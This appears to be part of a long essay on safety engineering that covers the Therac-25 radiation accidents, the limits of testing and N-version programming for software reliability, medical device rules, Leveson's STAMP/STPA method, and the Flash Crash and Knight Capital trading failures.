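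AECL's programming was poor even by the standards of its day. One person wrote the software over several years, with little documentation. AECL told the FDA that it had no single test plan or report for the software. Its quality assurance manager said the company had tested the program for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. A professor of computer engineering told Rose that he routinely warned undergraduates about the kind of counter that failed at Yakima.

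In a statement to Rose, AECL said that it had reacted quickly and that Leveson and Turner had described some events inaccurately, but it declined to say which ones.

The repairs of 1987 finally made the machine safe, mostly with old technology. They included the turntable sensor, a hardware interlock that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position, and a pulse monitor that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. According to Rose, AECL had at first proposed only software changes at a meeting of hospital physicists that March, but the physicists insisted on hardware. That autumn the Yakima team and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident. They disconnected the safety devices one by one and reloaded the old software, but the pulse monitor still stopped the beam. Rose found no further accidents at the hospitals still using the machine in 1994.

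### The case that a method was missing

In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, an FDA director wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency to find all the ways the software might fail. He argued that AECL's repair might fix the newly discovered fault, but that the machine's history gave him no confidence that there were no others. By then the FDA knew of at least two more features of the software that could accidentally expose a patient to radiation.

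Ed Miller, another FDA official, doubted that testing would solve the problem. Both known faults occurred only if an operator acted within a very short interval, and the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without revealing them. More testing might have helped somewhat, but later engineers showed statistically that very low failure rates are almost impossible to confirm by testing.

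The FDA made its approval of the repairs conditional on a new safety analysis, which AECL completed in 1988. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a companion piece to Leveson and Turner's article, describes the analysis, which combined FMEA, fault trees and a detailed inspection of the code. In the FMEA, AECL's engineers treated any combination of software faults as one event, and they did not count on the software to stop a problem it had started. In the fault trees, they assigned all software events the same failure rate of one per 10,000 hours, based on the program's past performance.

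That rate was much more cautious than the 1983 figures, but it still treated software like a part that wears out. Leveson and Turner compare using it to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. The analysis was nevertheless useful, because a June 1987 draft identified four potentially dangerous functions that the repair plan had not covered, including beam shutoff and the sweeping of the electron beam.

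The code inspection showed the limits of the existing methods. An outside consultant found no faulty path through the code that controlled the sweeping and the choice of energy, but could not be highly confident in either because the code was complex, it used variables extensively, and time was short. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner observe that there were few published analyses of this kind to copy. Their example is a 1989 study of the shutdown software at a nuclear plant, which a different division of AECL had written.

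*Software is infrastructure* (2025) stresses a common criticism of AECL, that nobody formally verified or systematically analyzed the safety-critical code. AECL could have inspected the code in 1983, as it did later, but the criticism is weaker because the company had hardly any established procedure to follow.

Later methods can expose the Tyler fault. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) presents a tool that uses simplified models of a machine and its operator's normal behavior to calculate which departures from that behavior the machine can tolerate. It showed that the Therac-20 tolerated strictly more departures than the Therac-25, and comparing the two revealed the race condition. With a software correction, the modeled Therac-25 became as robust as the Therac-20. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026)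 uses a newer technique and similarly finds that the machine can withstand repeated presses of the enter key, but not a change of mode after a wrong choice. Both papers used models built long after the fault was famous. In 1983 an analyst would first have had to realize that the model needed to include the timing of keystrokes.

### How much had to be new

Existing safety principles were enough to prevent these deaths. Interlocks and redundancy were standard on such machines, and they worked against this very error on the Therac-20. Existing methods were also enough to show AECL that it should keep them. Analysts already used FMEA to look for single points of failure, and an engineer who treated the whole program as one part that might do anything would have seen that it was one. AECL's engineers took roughly that approach after the accidents, and they could have taken it in 1983.

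The case supports the strong reading of "no new safety principles" for preventing accidents, that existing methods are enough if people carry them out properly. It gives that reading much less support for judging whether software is safe. Fault trees had no sound way to represent a programming error, the available tests were likely to miss one that depended on timing, and a careful inspection produced little confidence. Engineers needed new methods for this, as well as an accident model that did not start from broken parts, which Leveson later tried to provide with STAMP. The Therac-25 is not the clearest example of the need for such a model, because its programmer had made mistakes that a better programmer might have avoided. In most software-related accidents, according to Leveson, the program does what its requirements specify and the requirements are wrong.

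AECL could manage without the missing methods because the worst harm was easy to detect and stop. A simple circuit can measure the strength of a pulse, and switching off the beam leaves the patient safe. Miller relied on this when he wrote that the FDA could not be sure it had found every software problem but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophe. But interlocks designed to stop an overdose do not detect a beam that is too weak. Hospital physicists had also complained of faults that gave patients 10 to 30 percent less radiation than prescribed, which could leave a tumor undertreated.

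## Why testing and duplication could not make software safe, and what was added

Engineers had two standard ways to gain confidence in a machine whose failure rate they could not calculate. They could run it for a long time and count the failures, or install a second one in case the first broke. They tried both on software. These methods help with ordinary reliability, but neither can show that a complex program is safe enough to fly an airliner.

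### How long a test would have to run

The inputs that expose a programming mistake arrive unpredictably, so the program seems to fail at random. If it fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), the formula that Bell's engineers used for electronic parts.

A tester who has seen no failures would like to conclude that the true rate is r or lower. The tester can have confidence C in that conclusion if a program with a rate of r would have had only a 1 − C chance of passing the test. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

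t = −ln(1 − C) / r.

To establish an average time between failures with 95 percent confidence, a tester must run the system without failure for about three times that long, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Aviation authorities require some critical equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing to that standard would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. The 2,700 hours of use that AECL cited for the Therac-25 would support a rate of only about one failure in 900 hours, even if nothing had gone wrong.

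In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten reliability tests. One is to run many copies of a system at once. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait for its first failure is 10 billion hours. Running ten thousand copies would reduce that to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

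Another approach is to fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1 percent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. The last bugs would show up least often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

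Programs that handle few inputs need much less testing time. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, whereas some protective systems act only occasionally. If a system received one input a day, and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours would shrink to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

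Even a long enough test proves little if its inputs differ from those the program will meet in use. Thousands of hours of testing with slow typists would have made the Therac-25 seem safer but revealed nothing about how it behaved with fast ones. Testers also have to notice every wrong answer, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, they wrote, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator and the program that marked the answers were correct. Meanwhile, the requirement for a British reactor's protection system had become a hundred times stricter in twenty years.

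Engineers usually have evidence besides tests, such as the builder's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a good record combined with a long failure-free test should make an engineer more confident than either alone, but not dramatically so. For the most demanding uses, the combined evidence still falls short of showing the required reliability, often by several orders of magnitude. A team might build a program that reliable, but nobody would know until people had used it for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance already limited how much anyone could rely on software, since it did not allow them to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than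 once in 10,000 demands.

### Several programs and a vote

N-version programming, which researchers proposed in the 1970s, applies the idea of redundancy to software. Separate teams write their own programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority's answer. If each of three programs is wrong with probability p, and they fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same input is

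3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

or roughly 3p². Three programs that each fail once in a million inputs would together fail about three times in a trillion.

Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates of this method thought that voting among the programs' outputs would let companies test each program less, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

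*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

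The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

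Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. One condition required the program to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer overlooked the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in pure mathematics but not always on a computer with limited precision. Programmers at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places.

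Voting did help. An average program failed on about one input in 1,400, and an average group of three failed on about one in 25,000. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply that an average group would have failed on only about one input in 900,000.

### The objections to the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a founder of N-version programming, and three of his former students. According to *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990), the method includes rules that keep the teams isolated and make their programs as different as possible. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had instead tested a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too few acceptance tests. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams had written programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams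 removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened in their own experiment. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's specification was much longer than theirs partly because it dictated the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

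They conceded that students were not ideal subjects, though a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with none. They also claimed less than their critics supposed. They had rejected independence for only one problem and had not said that N-version programming was useless.

Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a group of programs as failing whenever most of them were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. The voter could then detect the disagreement and give no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft that needs continuous control, but Joseph's point has some force where there is a safe state to fall back on, as in Gothenburg, where the signals turn red when the two programs disagree.

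### How a small overlap undoes redundancy

Shared mistakes can cause common-cause failures, just as a shared power supply can disable two reactor shutdown channels. If some fraction of each program's failures comes from a mistake that all three programs contain, and the rest are independent, voting removes most of the independent failures but none of the shared ones. The table shows how many times more often a single program fails than a group of three.

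| Share of failures in common | Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs | Each program fails once in a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 330,000 |
| 1 percent | 77 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 10 |

If 1 percent of failures are shared, voting can make the system at most 100 times better. The loss is therefore greatest for the best programs, which engineers would want to use where lives are at stake.

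Testing is unlikely to reveal such a small overlap. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three programs fails about once in 100,000 hours, and a shared failure occurs once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for a century and probably never see a shared failure. If they assumed the programs failed independently, they would calculate that the system fails about three times in 10 billion hours, when it actually fails more than 300 times as often. No feasible experiment can therefore show that failures are independent in programs that almost never fail, although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often.

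Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the idea. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and did not think it was to blame.

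*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, testing twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88 to 91 percent. That was less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting helped even less when the programs came from the same model.

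### Rules that take software failure for granted

Regulators could not sensibly demand a failure rate that nobody could check. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the committee that wrote the software guidance for airliners openly acknowledged that it had found no sufficiently reliable way to estimate software errors. It therefore set no numerical limit and told developers which practices to follow.

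The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also began to regulate how companies develop software. A 1990 law gave it authority over the design of medical devices, and its 1996 quality rules required manufacturers to validate device software and analyze the risks. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA's guidance, defines validation as gathering evidence that software meets users' needs and works as intended. Testing provides part of that evidence, but manufacturers also need written requirements, design reviews, and records that link each requirement to the code and the tests. They have to validate the software again after a change. The FDA had found that software caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and that 192 of those 242 involved faults introduced by changes made after the product was first distributed.

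IEC 62304 (2006), an international standard for medical device software, deals with the missing failure rate by requiring manufacturers to assume a 100 percent probability for any software failure that could create a hazard. The standard then classifies software by how badly it could hurt someone. Software belongs to class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Higher classes require more work from the manufacturer, and only class C requires a detailed design for every unit of the program.

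Under this rule, AECL could not have assigned a probability of one in 250 million to "Computer selects wrong mode". The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it does not require data that a new program lacks. The standard also gives manufacturers a reason to keep independent hardware safeguards, because those that limit the harm can put the software in a lower class. Its weakness is that the class determines how carefully people must work, which does not establish how safe the result will be. Littlewood and Strigini criticized IEC 61508, a broader standard for safety-related electronics, for the same weakness. They found it astonishing that its users still could not agree on what compliance showed about a system's reliability.

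Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients, showed that the rules had not solved the problem. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009. Such reports do not prove that the pump was at fault, but in a 2010 review the FDA found software defects, confusing controls, and mechanical and electrical faults. In some pumps, the software could register one press of the zero key as two, which turns a dose of 10 into 100.

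The FDA responded by asking manufacturers for a safety case, as British nuclear regulators had long done. For the double zero, the manufacturer would need to go beyond a test report and argue, for example, that the software ignores a second signal that comes too soon after the first, that the pump warns of unusually large doses, and that nurses notice the warning.

A safety case can also become an exercise in persuasion. Leveson gives the example of a British military Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the people responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it was unsafe.

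### Safety as a control problem

These rules made companies more careful, but they did not include a method for finding accidents in which every part works. Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to provide one. In STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and accidents happen when the controls fail to keep it there. The controls can fail because of a broken valve, but also because of a badly chosen rule in the software, a missing sensor, or a manager who lets untrained people do the work.

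The basic unit of analysis is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or a computer) acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. For a person this is a mental model, and for a computer it may be a few variables in memory. If this model is wrong, the controller can do exactly what it was designed or trained to do and still cause an accident.

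STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on this model. Its four steps can be applied in hindsight to one control loop from the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, which Leveson describes in detail. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and produced gas.

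1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The losses are deaths, injuries and a destroyed plant. The hazard is that pressure in the reactor rises beyond what the plant can release.
2. **Draw the control structure.** In this loop, an automatic protection system measures the liquid level in a vessel connected to the reactor. When the level is too high, it closes the gas discharge so that liquid cannot get into the flare, which burns off waste gas.
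3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how the action "close the gas discharge" could be dangerous in each of four ways, shown in the table below.
4. **Work out why each could happen.** The reasons may lie in the feedback, the process model, the software's rules, the equipment or the organization.

| How the action could be unsafe | In this loop |
|---|---|
| The system does not take it | Liquid is too high and flows into the flare |
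| The system takes it in the wrong situation | Pressure is rising, and the gas can no longer escape |
| The system takes it too early or too late | The discharge closes after liquid has reached the flare |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The discharge stays closed while pressure builds |

At Moerdijk, the protection system closed the discharge while the pressure was rising, and nothing reopened it automatically. The relief devices worked but could not release the pressure fast enough, and the reactor exploded.

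The fourth step finds causes well beyond the valve. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and added heat. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. An analyst could turn these findings into requirements, for instance that heating must stop whenever the gas discharge closes, and that the plant must retest any catalyst whose composition changes.

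This is easier to see after the explosion than before it. A team doing STPA beforehand might also have believed that the chemicals could not react, but the method would still have led them to ask what happens if the discharge closes while pressure is rising for any reason. A HAZOP team might have reached the same question from the deviation "more pressure", but it might not have questioned a protection system that was working as designed.

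By the definitions used so far, STAMP is a new accident model and STPA is a new method, but neither replaces the old principles. Leveson presents STAMP as an extension that keeps component failure as one of several causes of accidents. STPA teams also often recommend familiar measures, such as an interlock, a better sensor or more training.

### How well STPA works

Companies in aviation, defense and the car industry use STPA widely, but Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared it with HAZOP. In many published comparisons, an inexperienced STPA team was compared with an expert HAZOP team, or the system was very simple.

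She considers a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant the best so far. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had missed one contributing cause, that a gas supply valve needed to close when another part of the plant shut down. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened. This team identified the causes of the fire and the measures that would have prevented it. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the plant less well.

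The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and the choice of plant favored STPA because HAZOP was already known to have missed something important there. The study also cannot show how often STPA would miss a hazard that HAZOP catches. A fairer trial would have both teams analyze many new plants, then compare their findings with what later went wrong.

Most of the favorable evaluations also come from people who developed or teach STPA. Leveson writes that experience shows the approach to be much more effective for complex systems that depend on software, but most of that experience lacks a comparison group. Companies that adopt a new method may be the ones that take safety most seriously. This does not show that the method fails, and its proponents have been more willing than most to call for better trials.

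Another criticism is that STPA produces no probabilities, so an analyst may end up with hundreds of scenarios and no way to calculate which matter most or whether the finished system is safe enough. Leveson left probabilities out on purpose, because risk in STAMP depends on how well the controls enforce the safety limits, and because she distrusts invented probabilities for software, such as those in AECL's fault tree.

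Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers often cannot justify the numbers, but draw the opposite conclusion. They regard probability as the natural way to express engineers' uncertainty about whether a system is safe. Even a dispute over which practices are best is about which of them make accidents rare enough. They therefore want engineers to state how confident they are in a claimed failure rate, and to report low confidence to regulators as a finding. A regulator could use STPA to look for missing controls and a statement of confidence to judge how much remains unknown.

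## Trading faster than people can step in: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Engineers developed most of the methods described so far for systems that one organization designs and controls, such as a missile, a reactor or a radiation machine. A stock market combines systems from many organizations. Exchanges run the central computers, but thousands of firms connect their own programs, which they change often and keep secret from one another.

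In algorithmic trading, software decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, and sends the orders. People write the programs and choose the strategy but do not approve each order. The fastest form is high-frequency trading, in which a program may hold what it has bought for a fraction of a second and earn a few pennies on it. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) explains that these programs follow simple strategies because a longer calculation would let a rival trade first.

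Older market safeguards relied on two assumptions that stopped being true: that a person could notice trouble and step in before it did much damage, and that the market as a whole would be safe if each firm controlled its own risks. The harm here is financial, which safety engineers also count as a loss.

Crashes sped up along with trading. In 1929 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, took three weeks to fall by 35 percent. On October 19, 1987, when computerized trading was new, it fell 22 percent in a day. On May 6, 2010, after already losing more than 300 points, it dropped about 600 more in five minutes, then regained most of those 600 points in the next twenty minutes.

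### Thirty-six minutes on May 6, 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on this "Flash Crash" in September 2010. It drew partly on *The Flash Crash* (2010) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a study of trading records from the E-mini market, where the crash began. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000, and it traded only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

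The regulators' account runs as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day of bad news about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They keep their holdings small, so they soon sold again, largely to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
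3. All this passing back and forth raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
4. By 2:45:28 the orders from waiting buyers had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.
5. The exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

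Volume is often a fair guide to how much selling a market can absorb. It was a poor guide on May 6, because many of the trades were the same contracts going around again. A simplified model shows the danger. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, and that all other trading comes to B contracts a minute. If the volume in one minute is V, the volume in the next is

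B + 0.09kV.

With k = 1, the volume settles about 10 percent above B. With k = 10, it settles at ten times B, and once k passes about 11, it grows without limit. This can happen even if the program has no errors, because a rule that is reasonable when the market responds weakly to the program's sales becomes dangerous when the market responds strongly.

Kirilenko and colleagues' data suggest that the E-mini came close to running out of buyers. Around the low point, investors who were cutting their holdings sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute. At that pace, buy orders for 1,050 contracts would have been used up in three to six seconds.

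The pause stopped the fall in the E-mini but did not cover individual stocks, many of which kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Dealers required to quote prices had posted these prices as placeholders, never expecting anyone to trade at them.

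Most prices had returned to sensible levels by 3:08 p.m. The exchanges canceled some of the wildest trades, but Cliff and Northrop's review for the British government, *The global financial markets*, reports that many traders thought the choice was arbitrary. Some who had lost heavily got nothing back. Currency markets had also swung that afternoon, and they had no procedure for canceling trades.

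### The dispute over the cause

The day after the report appeared, CME Group (2010) replied that the fund's sale was a genuine hedge and that the exchange's markets and safeguards had worked as designed. The sale was roughly 1.5 percent of the about 5.1 million E-minis traded that day, but that share is not very informative because the program sold 35,000 of its contracts in 13 minutes, when buyers were disappearing.

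Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among the 15,422 that traded E-minis that day, and compared their trading with the three days before. On those earlier days, the 16 together bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it didn't change. Traditional market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, bought about 14 fewer. During the fall on May 6, the fast traders' pattern barely changed. Their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000.

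Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the 16 high-frequency trading accounts did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they often took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, leaving slower traders with a worse price. Over a few milliseconds on a calm day, this does little harm. An investigator looking for a malfunctioning part would have passed over these accounts, since they traded on May 6 roughly as they had on May 5. The researchers acknowledge that others are unlikely ever to check the results, because the data are confidential.

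Normally, when a price falls in one market, traders buy there and sell in another, which spreads the selling pressure. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down on May 6, so a large seller had to rely on the buyers in a single market.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London's Heathrow Airport. He had been "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps away from the best price and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted using it for more than four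 hours on May 6. The program changed its orders over 81,000 times that day, but only 81 contracts from those orders traded. The orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders until he canceled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about five minutes before prices reached their low.

*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the trading millisecond by millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. It attributed the crash to poor market conditions and a large, badly executed sale, as regulators had in 2010. The finding about Sarao's orders is consistent with his admission that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He tried to manipulate the same market tens of thousands of times over five years, and it crashed like this once, so his orders cannot have been enough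 on their own. A judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his cooperation (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

These accounts disagree much more about the trigger than about the state of the market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". For safety, identifying the trigger matters less than the fact that an ordinary hedge could have set off the crash on a nervous day.

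### Forty-five minutes on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router ran out of control. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had tracked the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop on its own if it started.

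In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched the old function on. Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

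On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many had already gone through. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

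Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Assuming the position grew at a steady pace, it passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on a person to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

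In one attempted repair, the staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left the old code there to respond to the marker, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect it, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

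### An old lapse and a problem between firms

Knight broke an existing rule. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block duplicate or mistaken orders, and orders that exceed preset limits on the firm's capital, before they reach an exchange. Brokers had to comply with most of it by July 2011. Knight already had part of the remedy, since one of its trading groups used automatic shutdowns when certain strategies lost too much money.

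Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an essay by a software engineer, points out that a regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules require. That is a good reason not to read the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. People in safe organizations also depart from procedures all the time, so finding a departure before an accident proves little. Engineers under pressure learn to ignore routine error messages, and the order gives no figure for how many error emails Knight's staff received on an ordinary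 morning.

The objection applies most to the emails and the missed server, which look obvious only in hindsight, and less to the missing capital limit. Even without foreseeing Power Peg, anyone could have seen that a router sending thousands of orders a minute should stop when the firm exceeds its capital limit. Such a limit is an interlock, which stops runaway orders whatever their cause. On the Therac-25, AECL had left out the equivalent, a circuit that cuts off an excessive beam.

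No comparable lapse explains the Flash Crash. Cliff and Northrop note that the official report did not name any software bug as a cause. A regulator could have inspected the fund's program, the 16 fast traders and the exchange separately and found each working as intended.

### Halts, bands and limits

Regulators had first answered a market crash with an automatic stop in 1988, after the fall of October 1987. The later measures work at different levels:

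| Adopted | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Market-wide halts | Stop all stock trading after a large fall in an index |
| 2010 | Market access rule | Makes brokers block mistaken orders and orders beyond their limits |
| 2012 | Price bands for single stocks | Prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price, and pause trading if it stays at the edge of the band |
| 2014 | Regulation SCI | Makes exchanges and other central systems test their technology, plan for breakdowns and report failures |

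The market-wide halt did not trigger on May 6 because at that hour it required a fall of 20 percent, and the Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest. A market-wide halt also acts too late when a single stock drops to a penny in seconds. The price bands filled this gap and would have blocked the penny trades. Regulation SCI filled a different gap, but it mostly leaves out brokers such as Knight.

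On August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US stocks opened sharply lower and the bands had their first severe test. They set off more than 1,200 pauses in fewer than 500 stocks and funds. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to the value of the basket. When some shares in a basket had not started trading or were themselves paused, dealers could not work out what the fund was worth, so they offered poor prices or none. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, and some went through several pauses in a row.

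The bands worked as intended for each stock, but the trouble came from connections between stocks and funds, which rules for individual securities did not take into account. An earlier article published by the CFA Institute had found that the spread of trading across many venues helped to explain extreme price moves, and had concluded that the reforms would reduce but not eliminate the danger of another flash crash. Exchanges and regulators later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

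Vecellio (2014), in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, found a related weakness by applying Leveson's accident model, STAMP, to the E-mini. The exchange's safeguard stops trading if the next trade would fall outside a range of six index points, about half a percent. The stop ends after five seconds, a length set by exchange policy, whether or not buyers have returned. In Leveson's terms, the exchange could take the right action but end it too soon. Five seconds happened to be enough on May 6. Vecellio analyzes the problem only briefly and does not work out how the exchange should decide when the market is stable, which is the harder part.

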